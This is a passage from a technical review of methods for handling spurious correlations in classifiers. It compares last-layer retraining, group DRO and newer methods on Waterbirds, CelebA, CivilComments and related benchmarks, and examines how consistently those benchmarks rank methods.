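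The network predicts "waterbird" if the score is above zero. The method first trains the whole network with ERM on the ordinary training set. It then freezes everything below the last layer and splits the validation set in half. From one half it takes every image in the smallest group and an equal number from each other group, about 66 images per group on Waterbirds and 91 on CelebA. It then uses logistic regression on the features of these images to fit new weights w and a new bias b for the last layer.

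Fitting 2,048 weights to a few hundred images would normally overfit badly, so the regression has an ℓ1 penalty, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. The method uses the other half of the validation set to choose the strength of the penalty, and averages the final weights over ten random draws of the balanced subset. The original version scored 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, about as well as group DRO, which needs a group label for every training image.

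Refitting the last layer changes the weight on each feature but can't create new features. If ERM had learned only the background, the 2,048 features would hold no information about the bird, and no choice of w would classify waterbirds correctly on both kinds of background. Because a linear rule does so for more than 90% of them, the features must already contain information about the bird, and the original last layer must have given the background too much weight.

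A formula from Park and colleagues expresses the same idea. They show that, under simplifying assumptions, the error rate on the worst group is

Φ((S − C) / 2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. S measures how far the features differ between backgrounds within one class, multiplied by how closely the last layer's weights line up with that difference. C is the corresponding product for differences between classes on the same background. Taking C = 2.9 and S = 1.7 gives an error of 27% on the minority group, and reversing the sign of S gives 1% on the common group. If retraining brings S to zero and leaves C alone, the error becomes 7% on both. These values were picked to match ERM's accuracy on waterbirds on land, but they come close to the other results as well. A network that had not learned the bird would have a C near zero, and its error would then be at least 50% whatever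 the last layer did.

ERM's predictions also suggest that the networks don't rely on the background alone. A classifier that did would get every waterbird on land wrong, but trained networks get 60% to 75% of them right.

### Held-out data and class balance

The last layer has to be refit on examples the network was not trained on. Jo and colleagues list a version that uses only training data. It does well on Waterbirds but reaches only 80.7% on CelebA and 58.0% on CivilComments, where plain ERM scores 58.6%. The CelebA result is surprising because the training set has 1,387 blond men, while half of the validation set has only 91. The network has already fitted the 1,387, so their features are probably cleaner than those of blond men it has never seen, and a last layer fitted to them learns little about new cases. For this reason, Qiao and colleagues set aside a tenth of the training set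 before training.

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, separated the effect of balancing groups from that of balancing classes by refitting the last layer twice on held-out data, once with equal numbers from each group and once with equal numbers from each class. They used the four-group version of CivilComments, which pools all the identities, so their CivilComments scores are not comparable with scores on sixteen groups.

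| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments (four groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced ERM, without early stopping | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% |
| Class-balanced ERM, with early stopping (earlier work) | 74.5% | 76.8% | 78.9% |
| Last layer refitted on balanced classes | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% |
| Last layer refitted on balanced groups | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% |

Group balance adds 13 points on CelebA but only 1.4 on CivilComments. So on CivilComments, refitting mostly corrects for the rarity of toxic comments, and its success is weak evidence on whether ERM had relied on identity mentions. On Waterbirds, group balance adds nothing because the validation backgrounds are already balanced. The 81.9% in the first row is inflated because class-balanced ERM also trained on half of this balanced validation set, which raised the number of waterbirds on land from 56 to about 122.

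The CivilComments column repeats the 2019 pattern. Balancing the classes hardly helps a network trained without early stopping, but it helps a lot with early stopping or when researchers apply it to the last layer on held-out data. Memorization is probably the cause again. A network that fits every training comment has nearly zero loss on the toxic ones too, so giving them extra weight changes little.

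In another experiment, LaBonte and colleagues randomly split the training set, trained with ERM on one part and refitted the last layer on the other with balanced classes. This beat class-balanced ERM on the whole training set by up to 17 points without additional labels. They call the result unexplained, since minority examples are equally rare in both parts. Memorization would again explain some of the gain.

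### Evidence that refitting is not enough

Le and colleagues reproduced last-layer retraining in 2023 and reported the accuracy of every group on Waterbirds, averaged over five runs.

| Group | ERM | After refitting the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99.6% | 95.6% |
| Landbirds on water | 86.5% | 91.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 72.9% | 92.6% |
| Waterbirds on water | 96.5% | 95.1% |

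The reported worst-group accuracy of 92.6% is the accuracy on the group where ERM does worst. By the usual definition, the lowest accuracy of any group, it is 91.3%, because landbirds on water are now the weakest group.

The gap between the two groups of waterbirds shrinks from 24 points to 2.5, which is within sampling error or close to it. The gap for landbirds shrinks from 13 points to 4.2, which is still nearly six standard errors. The refitted classifier still does worse on landbirds when the background is water. It may still be using the background, or it may be responding to stray ducks and gulls in some of the water photographs, as described for the uncorrected dataset.

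Le and colleagues' main objection rests on a medical dataset, ISIC Skin, where the task is to tell malignant from benign skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in the training data were photographed with a coloured patch on the skin, and none of the malignant ones were. After the last layer was refitted, 96% of its weights were zero, compared with 65% on Waterbirds. Heat maps showed that some of the features with large remaining weights responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one. No linear layer can separate the two signals inside such a feature. Le and colleagues warn that these findings can't be extrapolated to other datasets, and that the heat maps may be inaccurate.

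Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) argue in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard key attributes in their later layers. They refitted a classifier on selected features from all layers and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. If they are right, retraining only the last layer can underestimate what the network represents.

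Visualizations of a network's features can make it look worse than its accuracies do. Park and colleagues drew two-dimensional maps in which images with similar features lie close together. For an ERM network trained on Waterbirds, the images cluster by background more than by bird, and their heat maps for ERM spread over the scenery. Noohdani, however, averaged over the training images and found that the network generally attended to the bird. Refitting can still succeed when images cluster by background, because such a map mostly reflects the largest differences between images, and a linear classifier can use a small difference just as well if it is consistent.

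### What the network knew beforehand

Since all these networks were pretrained, a successful refit might mean only that ERM preserved the bird features they already had. ImageNet's categories include albatrosses, pelicans and mergansers, which Waterbirds labels as waterbirds.

POTER, the reweighting method of Jo and colleagues, provides some evidence that this knowledge matters. It computes weights from pretrained features before any training on the task. On Waterbirds, it gave the two minority groups average weights of 6.3 and 10.2 and the two common groups 0.3 and 1.9, so the pretrained features clearly distinguish the backgrounds. They also seem to distinguish the birds, since forest landbirds mislabelled "waterbird" get low weights even though they share a background with the real waterbirds on land.

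Hair colour is different because ImageNet has no category for it. The network may have learned it from the 162,770 training faces, or it may have kept general colour and texture features from ImageNet.

Researchers often cite *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) for the claim that ERM learns adequate features for every group. Qiao and colleagues cite it this way and add that better representations will be needed to reduce the loss of average accuracy in robust methods. This is plausible, because refitting can only use what the features contain.

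Kirichenko and colleagues' results without pretrained weights come from other datasets. Results from training from scratch on Waterbirds would be hard to interpret, because a ResNet-50 trained on only 4,795 images would probably recognize birds poorly on any background. A low worst-group score could then reflect poor bird recognition in general rather than reliance on the background.

The effect of architecture is also hard to isolate from published scores. On CivilComments, Koh and colleagues got 56.0% with DistilBERT, while Park and colleagues quote 63.7% for ERM in a comparison that uses the larger BERT. Scores on Waterbirds differ by more than these eight points even among teams that all fine-tune a ResNet-50.

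### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The table lists worst-group accuracies from recent papers, with a few older methods for comparison. All the Waterbirds scores use the original labels, on which a perfect classifier would reach only about 93%.

| Method | Source of the scores | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | CivilComments groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Qiao and colleagues | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 55.6% | 16 |
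| ERM | Jo and colleagues | None | 62.6% | 47.7% | 58.6% | 16 |
| NCT | Garg and colleagues | None | 88.0% | 86.1% | not tested | – |
| SELF | LaBonte and colleagues | Validation, for model selection only | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 4 |
| Last-layer retraining | LaBonte and colleagues | Validation | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 4 |
| Last-layer retraining | Qiao and colleagues | Validation | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% | 16 |
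| GSR | Qiao and colleagues | Validation | 92.9% | 87.0% | 71.7% | 16 |
| POTER | Jo and colleagues | Validation | 90.9% | 90.4% | 71.0% | 16 |
| Group balancing | Qiao and colleagues | Training and validation | 87.6% | 84.3% | 72.0% | 16 |
| Group DRO | Qiao and colleagues | Training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% | 70.0% | 16 |
| SCER | Park and colleagues | Training | 91.2% | 91.4% | 74.0% | Probably 16 |

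SELF compares the predictions of an ERM network and an early-stopped copy of it on held-out data, collects class labels only for examples where their predictions differ, and fine-tunes the last layer on those examples. As few as 20 labels were enough. Qiao and colleagues list SELF as using no group labels, but LaBonte and colleagues used group labels to choose its settings.

Qiao and colleagues' method, GSR, refits the last layer on held-out training examples that have no group labels. It learns a separate weight for each example by estimating how a small increase in that weight would change the loss on a group-labelled set. The estimate accounts for how the refitted last layer would respond, and a version without that correction scored only 87.5% on Waterbirds. The best models did not give the groups equal total weight, which suggests that exact balance is not essential.

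SCER adds a penalty based on S and C from the formula above, so it changes the features as well as the last layer. Its advantage on Waterbirds depends heavily on the baseline. Park and colleagues report 78.6% for group DRO in their main comparison, but Sagawa and colleagues had already reached 91.4% in 2019, slightly more than SCER's 91.2%.

The two rows for last-layer retraining differ by less than two points on the image datasets and by almost 12 on CivilComments. Most of the gap on CivilComments must come from the grouping.

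NCT comes from Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*. It trains a network, sends the images it gets right to an "easy" branch and the rest to a "hard" one, and then trains a separate output for each branch. If a fraction ρ of the training images follow the cue, and the network's prediction follows the cue except in a fraction ε of cases, the share of minority images among its errors is

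(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / (ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)).

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, that share is 72%, although minority images make up only 5% of the data. An ERM network trained to the end follows the cue much less closely, as its scores on waterbirds on land show, so the assumption fits early training better. The sorting still worked in practice, with the hard branches receiving 82% of landbirds on water, 74% of waterbirds on land and 73% of blond men.

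Newer methods have made little measurable gain over the 2019 group DRO scores. On Waterbirds the best recent results are 1.6 points higher and are at the noise ceiling. On CelebA the best is 2.5 points higher, which is four or five photographs out of 180, and the methods that lead on one dataset often trail on another. Progress is clearer in reducing the number of labels that methods need. Group DRO requires a gender label for all 162,770 CelebA training photographs, while POTER needs labels only for the 19,867 in the validation set, and NCT comes within three points of group DRO without any gender labels.

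Most of these methods still lower average accuracy. In Jo and colleagues' comparison, ERM has an average accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds, 94.9% on CelebA and 92.1% on CivilComments, while POTER has 92.7%, 91.2% and 89.9%. Some loss is unavoidable if the test data contain the same correlation as the training data, because the cue helps on most examples.

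## Whether the benchmarks rank methods consistently

Scores from separate papers can't show whether a method that does best on Waterbirds also does best on CelebA and CivilComments, because every team tunes its networks differently. For their 2023 comparison, Yang and colleagues built a benchmark, SubpopBench, that runs every method in the same way. For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, kept the best one, and trained three networks with it from different random seeds.

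### How SubpopBench sorts the datasets

SubpopBench covers subpopulation shift, in which the test data contain the same kinds of example as the training data but in different proportions. Suppose an image has core features c and an attribute a, such as a background. An ideal classifier gives the label y the probability

P(y | c, a) = [P(c | y) / P(c)] × [P(a | y, c) / P(a | c)] × P(y).

Here P(c | y) / P(c) is the evidence from the bird, P(a | y, c) / P(a | c) is the evidence from the background, and P(y) reflects how common the label is. Only the evidence from the bird should stay the same when the data change.

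Yang and colleagues derive four causes of poor group accuracy from this formula and call them types of shift. In a spurious correlation, the attribute is evidence for the label in the training data but not in the test data. In attribute imbalance, some attribute values are rare, and in class imbalance, some labels are rare. In attribute generalization, the training data lacks some combinations of attribute value and label.

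Most datasets mix these types. For a waterbird in a forest, the background and the rarity of waterbirds both favor the wrong label. Forest is 19 times as common behind landbirds as behind waterbirds, and landbirds are 3.3 times as common overall, so the bird's appearance has to outweigh odds of about 62 to 1. The table gives the same two factors for a difficult group in each dataset, calculated from the training groups for the image datasets and the test groups for CivilComments. Normalized mutual information is 0 if the attribute gives no information about the label and 1 if the attribute determines the label.

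| Dataset | Types of shift listed | Normalized mutual information | Difficult group | Odds against its label from rarity of the class | Further factor from the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Spurious correlation, attribute imbalance, class imbalance | 0.67 | Waterbirds on land | 3.3 | 19 |
| CelebA | Spurious correlation, class imbalance | 0.11 | Blond men | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| CivilComments | Attribute imbalance, class imbalance | 0.02 | Toxic comments about Christians | 4.6 | 2.1 |

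The attribute is the main obstacle in Waterbirds, while in CivilComments the rarity of toxic comments matters more. CelebA is in between.

SubpopBench also uses its own version of CivilComments. Its test set has 71,854 entries, exactly the sum of the sixteen overlapping group sizes in *WILDS*, so it seems to count each comment once for every identity mentioned and leave out comments that mention none. About 18% of the entries are toxic, so the class imbalance is milder than in the full data, and SubpopBench scores aren't directly comparable with those from *WILDS*.

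The type of shift affects which remedies work. Yang and colleagues found that balancing only the training of the final classifier raised worst-group accuracy over ERM by an average of 8.1 points on datasets dominated by spurious correlation and 11.9 points on those dominated by class imbalance. It gave no gain under attribute imbalance and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points under attribute generalization. Balancing the training of the earlier layers instead gained 1.1 points under attribute imbalance and nothing elsewhere. A method that mainly rebalances the classifier should therefore rank high on Waterbirds and CelebA, but not necessarily on other datasets.

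### How well the rankings agree

Bell and colleagues used Pearson's r to measure how well methods' published worst-group accuracies in SubpopBench on one dataset predict their accuracies on another. Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated. Waterbirds and NICO++, a set of photographs of 60 kinds of object in six contexts such as grass or water, were negatively correlated, meaning that methods that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds, at 91.0%, and the second worst on NICO++, at 23.7%. The published *WILDS* results show similar disagreement.

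The correlations (r) calculated from the 19 methods in the published table are 0.38 between Waterbirds and CelebA, 0.45 between Waterbirds and CivilComments, and 0.72 between CelebA and CivilComments. Much of the difficulty in both CelebA and CivilComments may come from a rare class, which would help explain their higher correlation.

But the two results that Bell and colleagues emphasize each depend heavily on one method. MMD, which penalizes differences between the groups' feature distributions, scored 83.9% on Waterbirds but only 24.4% on CelebA. Without it, r for those two datasets rises from 0.38 to 0.70. For Waterbirds and NICO++, r is −0.15 with all the methods and 0.18 without last-layer retraining. With so few methods, neither −0.15 nor 0.18 is distinguishable from zero.

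NICO++ is also a very noisy test of worst-group accuracy. Yang and colleagues set aside 25 images of each combination of object and context for validation and 50 for testing, but some combinations have fewer than 75 images, so some test groups are very small. Four methods scored exactly 40.0% in all three runs, and in another setting two methods scored exactly 33.3% in all three. A score of 33.3% is impossible with 50 images, which confirms that the group was smaller. In a group of 15, the difference between 33.3% and 40.0% is one image.

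Last-layer retraining does seem to do worse than ERM on NICO++, though. Its average accuracy on more than 17,000 images was 75.6%, compared with 84.5% for ERM. When Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with eleven networks pretrained in different ways, last-layer retraining beat ERM on Waterbirds with all eleven, but on NICO++ it did worse than ERM with eight and better with one. This is probably because the new last layer needs about 120,000 weights to separate 60 classes and is trained on fewer than 9,000 validation images.

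Rankings can also change when the same methods are rerun. When Bell and colleagues reran them with the SubpopBench code, the best method on Waterbirds was LISA, at 87.0%, so last-layer retraining must have lost at least four points from its published 91.0%. One reason may be that Yang and colleagues chose the settings for the published scores by accuracy on the test set, to find the best each method could do, whereas Bell and colleagues chose them on the validation set. That difference can't explain why group DRO rose from 78.6% to 84.8%, which is still well below the 91.4% in Qiao and colleagues' table. The random draw of settings probably matters as much as the choice of method.

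### Three requirements for a benchmark

Since the benchmarks give conflicting rankings, Bell and colleagues ask which of them are valid tests of a method's ability to handle spurious correlations. They set three requirements:

- ERM failure: a network trained with ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of its group accuracies.
- Discriminative power: different methods should get different scores. They measure this by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
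- Convergent validity: scores should agree most with those on similar benchmarks. *BenchBrowser* (2026) applies the same idea to AI benchmarks in general.

The third requirement depends on how similar two benchmarks are, which they measure by comparing K, the difficulty that a spurious correlation adds to a task. For each benchmark, they plot its r with every other benchmark against the difference in K. The convergent validity score is how steeply r falls as that difference grows. A score of 0.41, for example, means r tends to fall by 0.41 for each unit of difference in K.

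The study covers coloured MNIST and eight benchmarks from SubpopBench. In coloured MNIST, the task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is low or high, and the cue is colour. CheXpert consists of chest X-rays, with the patient's race and gender as attributes. In MetaShift, the task is to tell whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, and the cue is whether the scene is indoors. In MultiNLI, the task is to tell whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the cue is negation words such as "no". ImageNetBG tests reliance on backgrounds but has no attribute labels. The researchers made Citybirds and Animals vs. Plants themselves. In the table, the two spreads are standard deviations in percentage points.

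| Benchmark | K | Spread between groups under ERM | Spread between methods | Convergent validity | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 | Last-layer retraining |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 | Class-balanced loss |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 | LISA |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 | Group reweighting |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 | Group DRO |
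| Coloured MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 | LISA |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 | Group DRO |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 | Group resampling |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 | Classifier retraining |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 | Group DRO |

NICO++ has the lowest K, at −0.47. Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments all pass, while ImageNetBG fails all three requirements, and MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail on convergent validity. Bell and colleagues stress that they are not criticizing MultiNLI, which was not designed to test for spurious correlations.

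The requirements have no numerical thresholds, so a pass is partly a matter of judgement. Animals vs. Plants passes on discriminative power with a spread of 3.0 points between methods, while ImageNetBG fails with 2.2. The requirements also overlap. Benchmarks with a large spread between groups under ERM nearly always have a large spread between methods, so it is hard to know whether discriminative power adds a separate test.

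### What K measures

K compares an ERM network with a reweighted one, in which small groups count for more during training:

K = log [ P(worst-group test labels | reweighted network) / P(worst-group test labels | ERM network) ].

The values are small enough that these probabilities are presumably averages per example. In that case, K is the ERM network's average loss on the worst group minus the reweighted network's. If the logarithms are natural, the reweighted network gives the worst group's correct labels about 3.7 times as much probability as the ERM network does on Waterbirds, and 11 times as much on CelebA. A negative K, as on NICO++, means that reweighting increases the loss on that group.

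Bell and colleagues prefer K to mutual information because mutual information depends only on how often the attribute and label occur together. Animals vs. Plants, a dataset of animal and plant photographs from Asia and Europe, shows the difference. Its groups are exactly the same sizes as those in Waterbirds, so region predicts class as well as background does in Waterbirds. But a simple classifier using a pretrained network's features could not predict the region better than chance. A cue the network can't detect does little harm, and K for this dataset is only 0.22.

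Several experiments on altered images support this reading. Strengthening the correlation raised K in both Waterbirds and CelebA. Covering the Waterbirds backgrounds with random noise lowered K, and replacing them with plain grey had much the same effect. Background noise made no such difference in a version where birds and backgrounds were unrelated. Putting the noise on the birds instead raised K, because the background is more useful to a network when the bird is obscured. Mutual information can't reflect any of the changes to the images.

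K was also fairly insensitive to how they calculated it. Using group DRO instead of reweighting gave almost the same values (correlation 0.97), and other learning rates and batch sizes gave correlations above 0.9. But they always changed the settings of both networks together. Since ERM's worst-group accuracy depends so much on tuning, K might change more if they tuned the two networks separately.

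Citybirds is a copy of Waterbirds that replaces water with streets and city centres, and forest with farms and fields. It has the same birds, group sizes and generating script. Both datasets have a K of 1.32, as they should if K is a sound measure, but the best method differs. On Waterbirds, LISA beat group reweighting by 0.3 points, or two test images. On Citybirds, reweighting beat LISA by two points, or about 13 images. Neither gap is clearly larger than sampling error, so the two datasets may rank these methods the same way, which a table listing only the best method would not show.

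Citybirds also affects the validity scores. It is nearly identical to Waterbirds and has the same K, and the two probably agree closely, which would make r appear to fall more steeply with distance in K for both. They have the highest convergent validity in the table. Each line is fitted to about ten points at most, so a single benchmark can change the slope considerably.

### What K leaves unclear

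As with CelebA, the high K for CivilComments may come partly from a rare class instead of the cue. About 17.5% of the training entries in SubpopBench's version are toxic, so balancing the two classes multiplies the odds of "toxic" by about 4.7. If an ERM network gives a toxic comment a 20% chance of being toxic, balancing alone raises that to 54%, and log(0.54 / 0.20) is 1.0, the same as the published K. That K would therefore be possible without any contribution from identity mentions, though this doesn't prove that they contribute nothing.

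K also depends on the model. Bell and colleagues used ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, and say that K values from the two can't be compared. That leaves only MultiNLI to compare with CivilComments, and a slope can't be fitted to one point. The convergent validity of 0.30 for CivilComments must therefore come from comparisons with image benchmarks. Because those comparisons are invalid by Bell and colleagues' own account, CivilComments' pass on that requirement and MultiNLI's failure both mean little.

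A benchmark's difficulty varies even among image networks. Yang and colleagues tested eleven pretrained networks, and ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranged from 39.6% to 82.7%. The highest score came from a network pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures. A K calculated for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet may be a poor measure of how much the Waterbirds backgrounds would mislead the Instagram-pretrained network.

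Finally, K depends on correct group labels. It detected the correlation less well as Bell and colleagues flipped more of the background labels, and it can't detect a cue that nobody has labelled. *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* argues that the group labels in standard benchmarks don't fully capture the spurious correlations in them. In CelebA, for example, a network might use hair length as well as gender.

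### Choosing a method from the most similar benchmark

If benchmarks with a similar K rank methods similarly, someone with a new dataset could calculate its K, find the valid benchmark with the closest value, and use whichever method does best there. Bell and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, treating each in turn as the new one. They compared this approach with using the method with the best average over all benchmarks, which is group DRO, or over only the valid ones, which is group resampling (drawing training examples equally often from each group). The table gives worst-group accuracies.

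| New dataset | Closest valid benchmark | Best method from closest benchmark | Group resampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CheXpert | 87.4% | 85.4% | 87.2% |
| CheXpert | Citybirds | 74.0% | 74.2% | 71.8% |
| Citybirds | Waterbirds | 88.5% | 88.2% | 89.5% |
| Coloured MNIST | Waterbirds | 71.1% | 71.0% | 70.8% |
| MetaShift | Coloured MNIST | 72.3% | 80.0% | 75.9% |
| NICO++ | MetaShift | 35.6% | 35.6% | 33.3% |
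| Waterbirds | Citybirds | 86.7% | 85.6% | 84.8% |
| Dollar Street | NICO++ | 59.3% | 58.8% | 58.7% |
| Average | | 71.8% | 72.3% | 71.5% |

They report that the closest benchmark gave the best result for five of the eight datasets. One of the five, NICO++, is a tie, and the other four are wins by 0.1 to 1.1 points. On CelebA, the winning margin amounts to less than one test photograph. On MetaShift, the rule lost 7.7 points because the closest valid benchmark was coloured MNIST, whose K is 0.62 higher. Averaged over the eight datasets, group resampling does slightly better than the rule. With a larger collection of valid benchmarks, the closest one would usually be closer and the rule might work better.

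Dollar Street was meant as the realistic case. It contains photographs of household objects from around the world, grouped by geographic region because image classifiers tend to do worse on objects from outside the West. On this dataset, the rule gained about half a point over either alternative. But it picked focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently, because that method scored highest on NICO++, at 37.8%. That score is the average of two runs at 40.0% and one at 33.3%, so the choice may have depended on a single image. In SubpopBench's published results, focal loss scored below ERM on NICO++.

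Dollar Street also has a low K, which suggests that spurious correlations are not its main difficulty. Bell and colleagues therefore ask whether methods designed for spurious correlations are the right way to reduce this Western bias.

Their more useful practical result may be that group DRO, group reweighting, group resampling and classifier retraining (which refits the last layer on balanced training data) all had a high median score and a small spread across benchmarks. None of these methods is new or complicated, and for someone who has group labels they are probably a safer choice than the latest top-scoring method on Waterbirds.

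### Work since 2024

Some results from 2026 suggest that the conflict between Waterbirds and NICO++ depends on how researchers set up the data. Yadav and colleagues compared last-layer retraining with group DRO on Waterbirds and on their own subsets of MetaShift and NICO++. Last-layer retraining was ahead by 0.7 points on Waterbirds, 5.7 on MetaShift and 11.2 on NICO++. In SubpopBench's version of NICO++, it had been 14 points behind. The new result weakens the case that last-layer retraining generally fails on NICO++, though it isn't a replication because the subsets differ.

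*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* studies a related problem, in which the test data come from different sources than the training data, and reaches a conclusion close to the ERM failure requirement. ERM often gets the highest accuracy on popular benchmarks for this problem. The paper argues that this happens because the test sets lack the changes in spurious correlations that would make ERM fail, so they can't measure robustness to such changes.

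The validity study has had a mixed effect on which datasets researchers use. Park and colleagues still tested on MultiNLI in 2025. In 2026, Jo and colleagues used four benchmarks that all meet the three requirements (coloured MNIST, Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments), but Bell and colleagues had asked researchers to stop using CelebA because of its gender label.

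## Comparison with fully planted cues and with natural data

Whether the three benchmarks behave more like data with planted cues or natural data depends partly on how well the cue alone predicts the label.

### What the cue predicts alone

A classifier with no information about an input makes the fewest errors by always predicting the most common label. Knowing the cue raises its accuracy only if a different label is more common among inputs with some value of the cue.

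In Waterbirds, always answering "landbird" is right for 76.8% of the training images, and answering by background is right for 95.0%, because most birds over water are waterbirds. In CelebA, always answering "not blond" is right for 85.1% of the training photographs. A classifier that uses only the person's gender can do no better, because most women in the photographs also have dark hair. Calling every woman blond and every man dark-haired would be right only 55.1% of the time.

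For CivilComments, the calculation has to use the test counts of the sixteen groups, which include a comment once for each identity it mentions. Always predicting "non-toxic" is right for 82.1% of these entries. Knowing the identity doesn't improve this accuracy, because most comments about each identity are non-toxic. Comments that mention some combination of identities might be toxic more than half the time, but the group counts can't be used to check this.

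Training with ERM doesn't minimize the number of errors, however. It minimizes the loss, and the usual loss for classification is −ln(q), where q is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. If a share p of the examples have one of two labels, a classifier that knows only this share has an average loss of at least

−[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)].

In CelebA, 14.9% of people are blond, so a classifier that gives everyone that probability of being blond has an average loss of 0.42. A classifier that knows the gender can instead give women 24% and men 2%, which lowers the average loss to 0.36, but it still answers "not blond" for everyone. The table gives both losses for all three datasets and for the stacked images of Shah and colleagues, in which a handwritten digit always agrees with the label.

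| Dataset | Accuracy of always giving the commonest label | Best accuracy from the cue alone | Share of the loss that the cue removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked digits and vehicles | about 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Waterbirds | 76.8% | 95.0% | 69% |
| CelebA | 85.1% | 85.1% | 14% |
| CivilComments | 82.1% | 82.1% | 4% |

By this measure Waterbirds is closer to the planted digits than to the other two benchmarks.

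A cue that never changes the best guess by itself can still decide a case when the other evidence is weak. Suppose the hair in a photograph has an appearance that is ten times as common among blond people as among dark-haired people. A classifier that ignores gender should put the chance of "blond" at 64%. One that uses gender should put it at 76% for a woman and 17% for a man, so its answer for the same hair depends on gender. If the appearance were a thousand times as common among blond people, the chance would be 95% even for a man. Gender therefore changes the answer only when the hair color is unclear, which happens more often for a network that recognizes hair color poorly.

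The same holds for comments, as in the earlier example where a mention of gay people raised the chance of toxicity from 20% to 53%.

A network therefore can't get good results on CelebA or CivilComments from the cue alone. A network that used only gender would never predict "blond" and would get every blond woman wrong, but ERM gets 89.1% of them right in Liu and colleagues' results. A model that used only identity mentions would never flag a comment. So networks trained on these two datasets can't be using the cue and nothing else, as they do in the most extreme results with planted cues.

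### Networks that ignored everything but the cue

Shah and colleagues tested for that extreme outcome by shuffling parts of the stacked test images shown to a trained network. When they swapped the digits between images at random and left the vehicles in place, the network's scores became no better than random. When they swapped the vehicles and left the digits, the distribution of scores hardly changed, so the vehicles barely affected even the network's confidence. This happened with four image architectures, including ResNet-50, although the vehicles are easy enough to learn. A network trained on the vehicles alone classified 95.4% of them correctly.

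They found the same pattern in tables of numbers with one simple feature and up to 249 complex ones. Neither averaging several networks nor adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately disturbed inputs, removed it. For a small network with one hidden layer, they proved that gradient descent puts nearly all the weight on the simple feature and leaves the weight on the complex one close to its random starting value.

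The numerical dataset with an imperfect simple feature is the closest to Waterbirds. The simple feature carries no information about a tenth of the examples. The networks scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on the training data and about 95% on new data, which is what the simple feature alone allows. They had memorized that tenth of the training examples without using the features that predict their labels, much as ERM networks fit all 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set. But they did no better than chance on new examples of this kind, whereas networks trained on Waterbirds classify most new waterbirds on land correctly.

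The Waterbirds test set is itself a kind of shuffling test, since half the birds in each class appear on each background. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) trained a pretrained ResNet-50 with ERM, and it classified 93.6% of the test images correctly. They then removed the 240 minority images from the training set, which made the background a perfect cue, like the digits.

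| Classifier | Accuracy on all test images | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Background alone | 50% | 0% |
| ERM, all training images | 93.6% | 74.9% |
| ERM, minority images removed | 68.4% | 33.4% |

Removing 5% of the images lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 40 points. This agrees with Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that networks can learn the vehicles when only a few digits disagree with them. But even with a perfect cue, the network still got a third of the worst group right, so it made some use of the bird, unlike Shah and colleagues' networks, which ignored the vehicle. The most likely reason is that it had already been trained on ImageNet, which includes many birds.

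The standard remedies fail without minority images because they have none to give more weight to. Group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 27.6% and last-layer retraining 15.1%, both below ERM. Roder and Schweighofer's own method reached about 92%. It trains a small detector on 287 images with hand-marked birds, uses it to separate birds from backgrounds throughout the training set, and pastes them together in new combinations. Sagawa and colleagues also made the test images by pasting birds onto new backgrounds, so the benchmark probably suits this method unusually well.

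### Coloured digits, where the cue beats the core feature

Coloured MNIST, introduced by Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues in 2019, is a different kind of planted benchmark. The task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9), but a quarter of the labels are flipped at random. Colour agrees with the resulting label in 80% of one part of the training data, 90% of the other, and only 10% of the test data. In training, the digit's shape predicts the label 75% of the time and colour about 85%.

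In coloured MNIST, relying on colour is the right choice on the training data, so even a learner with no preference for simple features would fail the test. The dataset can therefore measure reliance on a cue, but it is weak evidence for simplicity bias. In Waterbirds, the bird predicts the label better than the background does, apart from the three mislabelled songbirds, so relying on the background lowers accuracy on the training distribution.

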